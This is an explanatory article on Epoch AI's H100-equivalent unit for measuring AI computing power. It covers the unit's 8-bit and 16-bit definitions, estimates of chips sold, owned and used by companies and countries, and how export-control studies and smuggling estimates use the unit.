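# H100-equivalents: Epoch AI's unit for measuring AI computing power

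## What the unit counts, and how Epoch AI first used it in 2024 and 2025

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing power for artificial intelligence. It expresses the peak arithmetic speed of a collection of AI chips as the number of H100s that would match it. The H100 made up most of Nvidia's AI chip sales in 2023 and 2024. A hundred thousand H100e may be a hundred thousand actual H100s, more chips that are slower, or fewer that are faster. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses the unit to report how much AI computing power exists, who owns it and how much is at a single site. The group gathers data on what drives AI, how capable it is becoming and what effects it has, as it explains in *Making sense of AI*.

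Counting AI chips is simple but misleading, because some are many times faster than others. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs) for this work, and Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs). In 2019 the leading AI machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. In 2024 Meta ran a cluster (a large group of AI chips at one site) of about 25,000 H100s, which was about seven times as fast as Summit despite having fewer chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Summit at 3,492 H100e and the Meta cluster at 24,576.

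### The speed of a chip

Speed here means arithmetic operations per second. Engineers write FLOP/s when the operations are on floating-point numbers, the usual way computers store fractions and very large or small values, and OP/s when the numbers may be of any kind, including whole numbers.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number and in what way. FP16 and FP8 are floating-point formats of 16 and 8 bits, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but takes less memory and less work. Until the 2010s, developers mostly trained models in 32-bit formats. They moved to 16 bits late in that decade and, according to Pilz and colleagues in 2025, were starting to move to 8. Epoch AI keeps the speeds of more than 180 chips in a separate dataset, taken mainly from the manufacturers' datasheets.

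Nvidia's datasheet lists the SXM version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format (FP16) and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit format (FP8). An asterisk marks both figures as assuming sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Without sparsity the figures halve, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. Epoch AI uses the dense rates, which apply when the chip computes every number. These are about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Since 1,979 trillion is both the sparse 16-bit rate and the dense 8-bit rate, anyone who confuses the two will be off by a factor of two.

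These are all peak rates, the theoretical maximum for each chip, and real workloads fall well short of them. Pilz and colleagues assume that chips reach 40% of peak when they calculate how large a machine a given training run needs.

The conversion itself takes one line:

H100e = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100)

The format to use for the two rates remains open. Epoch AI chose different formats in different early publications, and the choice can change a result by half.

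### Who owned the chips in 2024

Few companies publish how many AI chips they own, so Josh You and David Owen of Epoch AI estimated the numbers in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (October 2024). They compared chips by their "tensor-FP16" rate, which is how fast a chip's matrix-multiplication circuits do 16-bit arithmetic. They counted an H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s.

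The estimate started from Nvidia's data-center revenue, which came to $111 billion over the ten quarters from early 2022 to July 2024. Epoch AI attributed 80 to 85% of that to AI chips and the rest to networking equipment, which left about $90 billion to divide by the price of a chip. For simplicity, You and Owen treated everything sold in 2022 as an A100, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 to $15,000, and everything sold later as an H100 at $20,000 to $40,000. The result was roughly 3 million H100e. Most of the uncertainty in that total comes from the H100's price. Around $80 billion of the chip revenue falls in the H100 period, which works out to 4 million chips at $20,000 each but only 2 million at $40,000.

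Nvidia's filings report how much revenue its largest customers bring in but do not name them, so You and Owen then compared the filings with Bloomberg data on what the big technology companies spent on Nvidia products. The shares remained uncertain, at 12 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue for the largest buyer and 5 to 12% for the smallest of the four they modelled. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws prices and shares at random many times, to turn these ranges into a range for each company.

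Epoch AI needed a second method for Google, which did not sell its TPUs and so had no TPU sales revenue to divide. It used reports from two semiconductor research firms. TechInsights had estimated TPU production from the revenue of Broadcom and of memory suppliers. SemiAnalysis had reported that Google's TPUs sat in data centers drawing more than a gigawatt. Converting that electricity use into computing power, without a chip count, gives about 650,000 H100e if the whole fleet is as energy-efficient as the TPU v4.

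The data-graphics site Voronoi reproduces the company totals: 1.24 million H100e for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft (with OpenAI), 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. Voronoi also assigns 320,000 of Google's total to TPUs, which is too low to be consistent with Epoch AI's 650,000 or the "at least 600,000" in The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*. Someone probably swapped the TPU and Nvidia figures, in which case Google has 320,000 H100e in Nvidia chips and about 920,000 in TPUs.

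The ranking is by ownership, which is a poor guide to use, since OpenAI rented its computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google. Some chips also reach their owners through resellers such as Supermicro, so the largest companies may own more chips than Nvidia sold them directly. Pricing every chip as an H100 causes little error only if other models cost about the same per unit of speed. You and Owen note that this is not true of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China, but they judged its share of sales too small to matter much.

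Epoch AI also used a different method to estimate the total stock of Nvidia computing power. It took the mix of chip models from its dataset of known clusters, scaled that mix up until the spending matched Nvidia's revenue, and then subtracted chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years. Using data up to the end of 2024, it estimated the stock at 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the dense 16-bit rate, or about 4 million H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The stock had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, and Hopper, the H100's chip generation, made up 77% of it.

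The known clusters accounted for only about a fifth of the money, so the estimate assumes that the unseen clusters hold a similar mix of chips. The total stayed between 3 and 5 × 10^21 when Epoch AI varied the yearly fall in chip prices, the delay between sale and first use, and the lifespan of a chip. The estimate passes 3 million H100e in the third quarter of 2024, in line with You and Owen's figure, but both rest on the same Nvidia revenue, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate excludes TPUs and other companies' chips, and Epoch AI thought that TPUs alone might provide a comparable amount.

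### The dataset of clusters

Revenue can be used to estimate roughly how many chips exist, but not where they are. To find out where, Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists of supercomputers, and assembled a dataset of about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. A machine qualified if it had chips suited to AI, was on one continuous campus and, when it started up, had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest such machine then known. Epoch AI first published the data as "AI Supercomputers", but later renamed it *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) because many of the machines also do work other than AI. Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and directs readers to a newer one, Frontier Data Centers.

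The main finding of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is that the speed of the leading machines, measured at 16 bits, rose 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6 times a year, contributing about equally to this growth. By March 2025 the largest machine was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a total of 200,000 H100s and H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so Colossus also comes to 200,000 H100e.

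The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and its coverage is uneven. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), it includes 20 to 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and 43% of Meta's chips but none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues therefore declined to compare companies. They did compare countries, and found about 75% of the recorded 16-bit computing power in the United States and 15% in China. There was some support for this comparison, because the dataset also covered 10 to 20% of the total that the market research firm IDC gave for China. Still, so much is missing that a single large addition could shift the shares.

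### One machine, two answers

The dataset gives a figure in H100e for each cluster. To calculate it, Epoch AI divides the cluster's highest recorded rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the 8-bit rate of one H100. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the result is not well defined and that readers should treat it "more as a 'sense' instead of a precise measurement". It also says the figure works fairly well for machines since about 2021 and less well for older ones.

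Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge that began work in 2022, shows what can go wrong. It has 37,632 MI250X chips from AMD. AMD rates the MI250X at 383 trillion operations per second in FP16 and at the same 383 trillion in INT8. The sum then runs:

37,632 × 383 × 10^12 = 1.44 × 10^19 OP/s

Dividing Frontier's peak rate by the H100's 8-bit rate of 1.979 × 10^15 gives 7,283 H100e, the figure in the dataset. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit rate of 0.989 × 10^15 gives about 14,570. The 8-bit count is half as large because an H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while Frontier's MI250X chips run at the same speed in both formats. Both figures are correct, since each is the number of H100s that Frontier can replace on paper for work in that format.

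Both conversions appear in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. For the history of record-holding machines Pilz and colleagues divide 16-bit rates by 16-bit rates, and elsewhere they use the rule of the dataset, a difference they acknowledge in a footnote. They had a reason to prefer 16 bits for trends. Few developers trained models in 8 bits in the early 2020s, so a machine that offered the format would have looked stronger than it was in practice. (Epoch AI has since settled on the 8-bit rate for every chip.)

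The choice matters for countries too. Pilz and colleagues give national totals both in FLOP/s, their usual notation for 16-bit speed, and in H100e under the dataset's rule. Dividing the FLOP/s by the H100's 16-bit rate puts the two side by side:

| Operational in March 2025 | H100e, 16-bit rates | H100e, dataset's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | about 14,570 | 7,283 |
| Clusters in the United States | about 920,000 | 850,000 |
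| Clusters in China | about 190,000 | 110,000 |
| Clusters in the European Union | about 57,000 | 50,000 |

The American lead over China is just under 5 to 1 in the middle column and nearly 8 to 1 in the right-hand one, for the same machines. Some of the drop in China's total may come from chips that, like Frontier's, are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, and some may come from missing data. In the version of the dataset that Epoch AI documents, 442 of 482 clusters have a 16-bit rate and only 237 have an 8-bit rate. Where the 8-bit rate is missing, the rule uses the 16-bit rate but still divides by the H100's 8-bit rate, so missing data can halve a cluster's count, as chips with no 8-bit speedup do.

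### The total of 79 million

Adding up the whole dataset can produce a much larger error, because it also lists clusters that nobody has built yet. The "Status" field marks these as planned. Pilz and colleagues excluded 113 planned clusters before calculating anything.

A widely shared figure seems to have been published without that step. Voronoi claimed that the ten leading countries "collectively operate 496 major AI clusters" with the power of 79 million H100s, and credited Epoch AI's data. The numbers match *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the Texas company TRG Datacenters, which The National covered in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (August 2025). TRG's totals for the ten countries add up to 79.3 million H100e, and its cluster counts add up to 496.

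TRG's ranking implies far more computing power than existed in summer 2025. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips delivered worldwide amounted to roughly 15 million H100e. Its May 2026 estimate, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, was only around 20 million, a quarter of the total that TRG's ranking implies for the previous summer. TRG's figure for the United States, 39.7 million, is 47 times what Pilz and colleagues found in operation there in March 2025.

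TRG Datacenters credits the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100e from 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as fast as 123 H100s, and no chip that fast was on sale. Planned sites can easily explain the number, since their builders often announce a power supply years before they choose the chips. In those cases Epoch AI sometimes estimates a cluster's speed from its planned power. For sites several years off, it assumes that chips' performance per watt will grow by a factor of 1.26 each year. The dataset then lists H100e for these clusters without a chip count.

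Counting planned clusters as if they were already built also changes the ranking of countries. TRG ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world and China seventh, with 400,000 H100e, but China ranks second when only the operational clusters in the same dataset are counted. An estimate of installed computing power should therefore exclude planned clusters, and the remaining clusters cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total.

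## The 8-bit definition of 2026 and the estimates built on it

In January 2026 Epoch AI launched AI Chip Sales, a dataset that estimates how many AI chips each large designer has sold, quarter by quarter. The dataset came with one rule for H100-equivalents, in place of the 16-bit conversion of 2024 and the mixed rule for clusters:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit OP/s ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit OP/s)

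Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was widely used in 2023 and 2024, and because a number of chips is easier to picture than a total of operations per second. It chose 8 bits because it understands that the major AI labs now commonly use 8-bit formats for training and for inference (running a trained model to produce output).

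### Whether the number format matters

Epoch AI argues that using another number format would rarely change the result, since a chip's speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. A fleet with 100,000 of each of four chips can be used to test this. The GB300 in the last row is a version of the B300, which made up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025.

| 100,000 of each | 8-bit rate (trillion OP/s) | H100e at 8 bits | 16-bit rate (trillion OP/s) | H100e at 16 bits |
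|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 31,500 | 312 | 31,500 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 100,000 | 989 | 100,000 |
| TPU v7 | 4,614 | 233,000 | 2,307 | 233,000 |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 253,000 | 2,500 | 253,000 |
| Whole fleet | | about 617,000 | | about 617,000 |

The argument fails for chips that, like Frontier's, are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Google rates its TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, so each one counts as 0.14 H100e at 8 bits and 0.28 at 16. The difference hardly affects the world total of more than 15 million H100e, because the roughly 263,000 TPU v4s in Epoch AI's sales data come to 36,000 H100e at 8 bits and 73,000 at 16. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI (2026) still substitutes the 16-bit rate.

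US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit width of the number format. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). If two chips both reach their highest TPP at 8 bits, the eights cancel and the ratio of their TPPs equals the ratio of their H100e values. Nvidia's H20, for example, has a TPP of 2,368 and equals 0.15 of an H100 by either measure.

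The two measures differ when a chip reaches its highest TPP in a format other than 8-bit, because the export rules count the highest value. The TPU v4's TPP is 275 × 16 = 4,400, or 0.28 of an H100's, which is twice its value in H100e. A chip that ran more than twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits would also rate higher on TPP than in H100e.

### Estimating the number of chips

For most chips the ratio in the formula comes straight from a datasheet. The number of chips is much less certain, because designers rarely publish it, and Epoch AI has to estimate it differently for each one.

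The estimate for Nvidia, the largest seller, refines the revenue method that You and Owen used in 2024. It starts from Nvidia's revenue for data-center computing, $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives told investors about the sales mix, and divides each model's revenue by a range of likely prices. The range for an H100 or H200 in 2024 was $25,000 to $32,000.

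Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates. In late 2025 he said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI reads the 6 million as 3 million, because Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately. Its own model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. At about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, Huang's figures total 11.6 million H100e and the model's total 10.7 million, about 7% less.

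AMD reports a single revenue figure for data centers, which combines AI chips with ordinary server processors. Epoch AI relies on AMD's disclosures that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and first passed $1 billion in a quarter that spring. For other quarters, Epoch AI has to guess what share of the revenue came from AI chips. Its guess for the second quarter of 2025 is 25 to 40%.

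Epoch AI's calculation for Google's TPUs is longer. Google buys them from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and arranges production. Broadcom took in $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking in its fiscal year 2024. Its executives say custom AI chips make up 65 to 70% of such revenue, or $8 to 8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. To estimate the price of a chip, Epoch AI adds up the costs of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit, probably around 60% of the price. A TPU v7 that costs about $5,000 to make would cost Google about $12,000.

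To estimate chip numbers from spending, Epoch AI also has to assume which TPU models Broadcom was making in each quarter. In January 2026 it revised these assumptions, mainly so that newer models entered production faster. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%. A TPU v6e counts as 0.93 H100e, while the v5e it replaced counts as 0.20.

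The first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was far too high. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) based it on two sites that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. The sites were estimated to hold 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, perhaps half of all Trainium2s, which gave a range of 2 to 3 million and a central figure of 2.5 million. A note in the Epoch AI sales table expressed relative confidence that shipments exceeded 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that number in March. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, roughly 5% of the world total at the time. Epoch AI has also lowered its estimate for the two sites to about 1 million chips, nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total.

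For Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese designs, Epoch AI combines counts by other analysts, who disagree widely about 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer 910C. Bernstein projected 350,000, plus as many of the older 910B, and the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000 Ascends of all types. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e for the year, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, since Bernstein's counts would come to about 390,000 H100e. The conversion to H100e is uncertain here too, because Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rate for the 910C and assumed it was double the 16-bit rate.

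The dataset later added Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Cambricon's annual report implies that it sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2025. At 0.26 H100e each, those chips total less than 30,000 H100e, but that ratio is doubtful because published speeds for the chip vary.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the median, but Nvidia's are narrower. For the third quarter of 2025, the table gives a range of 461,000 to 638,000 for Nvidia's B300s, compared with 24,000 to 78,000 for Google's TPU v7s.

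### What the totals include

The sales figures aim to count chips that are ready to install, some of which are not yet in a data center. They also include every chip counted since the data began, because Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. This makes little difference so far. The chips in the table for 2022 add up to about 280,000 H100e, so removing all of them would lower a total of 15 million by only 2%.

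Epoch AI's estimates leave out some makers of AI chips, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and startups such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, though most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks the missing makers together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but it bases this partly on fairly limited research. The estimates also leave out gaming GPUs, which can run small AI models.

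### Sold, owned, used and installed

Epoch AI has separate datasets for chips sold, owned, used and installed at particular sites. AI Chip Owners breaks down the total stock by the companies and other entities that hold it. For each holder, Epoch AI lists the chips by model, with data from early 2022 onward, and converts them to H100-equivalents with the same 8-bit rule.

Google owns far more computing power than its AI lab, Google DeepMind, uses. Epoch AI assumes that Google owns all the TPUs in its estimates up to the end of 2025. In the January 2026 version of the sales table, these TPUs total about 3.1 million H100e by early November 2025, not including Google's Nvidia chips. At the end of that year, Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100e. Google rented much of the rest to other companies or used it for its own products.

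The 1.6 million comes from AI Chip Users, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026. It covers five American labs and counts the computing power that each one uses for research, training and inference, whether the lab owns the chips or rents them. These are the estimates for the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Lab | Median, million H100e | 90% interval, million H100e |
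|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power from its electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match Nvidia's sales mix, with a delay of about one quarter for installation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), including each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s, which equal 1,210 H100e. This is why OpenAI's computing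 power grew 4.5-fold in 2025 while its electricity use only tripled.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from what the company spent on cloud services and the price of renting an H100 for an hour. That gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from electricity. For the end of 2024, the two estimates were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000.

Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it relies on a rival's estimate. In a memo for investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of what OpenAI had. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, the main uncertainty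 is how the parent companies divide up their chips.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates chip designers had sold.

AI Data Centers, which began as Frontier Data Centers, uses satellite images and company statements to estimate the computing power installed at individual sites. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, compared with 10 to 20% in the older cluster dataset. The estimates for single sites generally have 80% intervals of a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

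The largest site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its table lists owners and users separately. For example, SpaceXAI owns the original Colossus site, but the listed user is Anthropic.

Another dataset, AI Chip Imports, tracks which countries receive the chips. In it, 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

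### How fast the total is growing

When Epoch AI launched its sales data in January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Those chips could draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting other data center equipment. By mid-2026 the estimate was about 20 million H100e, including more than 10 million sold in 2025. Part of the increase probably comes from the last months of 2025, which the January data did not fully cover.

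Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. In January 2026 it estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means a doubling every seven months. By November its estimate was about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

Both rates describe how much computing power companies buy each quarter, but the 3.3 figure includes the boom that followed ChatGPT. In the January sales table, quarterly sales rose nearly sixfold in a year, from about 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 at the end of 2023. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they rose from 920,000 to 3.9 million, or about 2.6 times a year. A trend line through the whole period therefore gives a growth rate between the two.

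The starting dates of the data probably push the 3.3 up a little. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the table only in 2024, so some of the jump at the start of that year is due to their addition. They account for a quarter of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024 in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI nevertheless considers the gap in the earlier data minor, on the grounds that these companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024.

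Epoch AI presents the 3.3 as growth in total available computing capacity, although it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The stock and the sales grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for some time. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster for a while, because it started from a small base. Nvidia and Google have data from before 2024, and their combined sales in the last quarter of 2024 were 2.9 times those of a year earlier. Over the same year their cumulative total grew 3.6 times, from 1.6 to 5.6 million H100e. (The growth of 2.5 times a year that Pilz and colleagues found is a separate result, for the speed of the leading single machines at 16 bits.)

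Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

Shipments of Google's chips grew much faster than the market in mid-2026. In the three months to August 2, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, as Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The January table lists only 3.1 million H100e for all TPUs from late 2022 to early November 2025.

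The new shipments average 2.5 H100e per chip, and a TPU v7 is only 2.3, so some of the new chips must be faster than a TPU v7. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company had begun shipping the newer TPU v8i to Google, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Tan also said that Broadcom had delivered large numbers of TPU v7s to both Google and Anthropic, so from 2026 on, TPU sales are no longer a reliable measure of how many TPUs Google owns.

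## How export-control studies, treaty proposals and forecasts use the unit

Much of the work that adds up chips of different speeds concerns US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Judging the effect of a permit for 100,000 chips requires working out how much computing power they would add to what China already has.

### A lead of 21 times or 49 times

In December 2025 the US government was deciding whether Nvidia could sell China the H200, the best chip of the Hopper generation. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimated how far such sales would shrink the American lead in computing power. Its unit works like the H100e, but the reference chip is Nvidia's newer B300, running at 8 bits. The choice of reference chip doesn't affect the size of the lead, because both countries'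 totals are divided by the same number, but the choice of number format does.

Khan and colleagues compared how much computing power the United States and China would each get from chips produced in 2026. If China received no American chips, by trade or by smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much as China at 8-bit rates and 49 times as much at 4-bit rates.

The gap between the two figures comes from the newest Nvidia chips. A GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, so it counts three times as much if developers can use the 4-bit mode. Hopper chips and the Huawei chips in the study have no such mode. Khan and colleagues assumed that Nvidia would supply 63% of American production, all of it able to calculate in 4 bits. They added 7% for Google's TPUs, which make up about 13% of production. The TPUs' 4-bit mode handles only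 whole numbers, which helps with inference but not with training, so they counted roughly half. At 4 bits, then, 70% of the American total triples and 30% stays the same:

0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.4

Multiplying 21 by 2.4 gives about 50, which matches the published 49 apart from rounding. China's total does not change.

With TPP, the measure in US export rules, the same calculation gives a lead of about 28 times. This falls in between because tripling a chip's speed while halving the bits raises its TPP only 1.5 times. The institute's earlier study of Blackwell sales used TPP and found a lead of 31 times.

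The 8-bit figure was more realistic for late 2025. Industry experts told the institute that AI companies were not yet getting the extra 4-bit speed when they trained models. OpenAI had used 4-bit numbers in training its GPT-OSS model, but mixed them with longer ones, which forces the chip to use its slower 8-bit circuits. Khan and colleagues expected companies to make partial use of the 4-bit mode in 2026, which would put the lead between the two figures.

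They then modelled nine scenarios for H200 exports. In each, China's government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies and smugglers still bring in some Blackwells. Chinese demand varies, and where factories cannot expand fast enough, making H200s for China leaves fewer Blackwells for everyone else. The results for unlimited exports are:

| American lead in 2026-produced computing power | 8-bit rates | 4-bit rates |
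|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports, smallest effect | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports, largest effect | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

The study's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2. Exports would cut the lead by a factor of at least five, while the choice of format changes it by a factor of at most 2.3, so the argument that exports would erode the lead holds in either format.

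How many H200s China would buy depends on what they cost to run, which a count in H100e leaves out. The institute's figures make it possible to redo that sum. A server with eight B300s reaches 36 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits and one with eight H200s reaches 16 × 10^15, so matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. In the reference cluster, servers make up 71% of the cost, networking 19% and energy 10%. H200 servers rent for $22.58 against $41.24 and draw 10.2 kilowatts against 15.1. With the cost of the B300 cluster set to 1, the H200 cluster costs:

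- servers: 0.71 × 2.25 × (22.58 ÷ 41.24) = 0.87
- networking: 0.19 × 2.25 = 0.43
- energy: 0.10 × 2.25 × (10.2 ÷ 15.1) = 0.15

The total is 1.45, close to the 50% extra cost that Khan and colleagues report. If the B300s ran at 4 bits, the H200 cluster would cost about 4.4 times as much for the same speed.

### The thresholds in US law

US law sets its limits in TPP per chip and does not cap a buyer's total H100e. Under the Commerce Department's rules of October 2023, a data-center chip falls in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The TPP limits of 4,800 and 1,600 equal 0.30 and 0.10 of an H100. In January 2026 the department began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both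 conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second.

Whether a chip exceeds the 21,000 TPP limit can depend on the number format. Nvidia's B30A, which the Trump administration had refused to let China buy, has about half the speed of a B300, or roughly 2,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 7,500 trillion at 4 bits. Its 8-bit rate would give a TPP of 20,000, just under the limit, but its 4-bit rate gives 30,000. The higher value counts under the law, so the B30A exceeds the limit, although its H100e rating would be only about a quarter higher than the H200's.

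Export approvals do not show how much computing power has reached China. The Commerce Department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all were as fast as an H200, they would add 879,000 H100e, over 40% of what China had at the end of 2025. But the records list the chips as approved, not shipped. ByteDance and Tencent received a limited number of H200s in August 2026, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The US apparently allows each company up to 100,000, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

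### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI's Chip Imports data, launched in October 2026, covers deliveries instead of permits. Its *Geopolitics of AI* describes the inputs as customs records from around the world and data on domestic production. The data put 72% of the computing power since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That ratio of about 7 to 1 is much smaller than the 21 to 1 from Khan and colleagues, but the two do not conflict, because Khan and colleagues looked only at new chips from a single year and assumed that none crossed from the American side to China.

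A customs record can give the value of a server shipment without showing how fast the chips inside are, so converting dollars into H100e requires a price and a guess at the chip model. That guess matters when interpreting a discrepancy between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia from April 2024 to June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The prices, $80,000 to $150,000 per server, fit AI servers. Stewart (2026) notes in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the pattern is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

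If all of the missing $3.2 billion was spent on H100s at $25,000 each, it bought 128,000 H100e. In a criminal case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of hardware went to a front company. Epoch AI converts that to about 141,000 H100e, with B200s making up half of the chips. At the same price per H100e, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000. The 128,000 figure is more likely for Malaysia, because according to the Supermicro case, B200s entered the trade only in April 2025.

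Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One part of the estimate starts with the almost 300,000 H100e that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then scales that figure up to include undetected cases. Its central assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, and its median is 530,000 H100e. The other part multiplies the number of vendors on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

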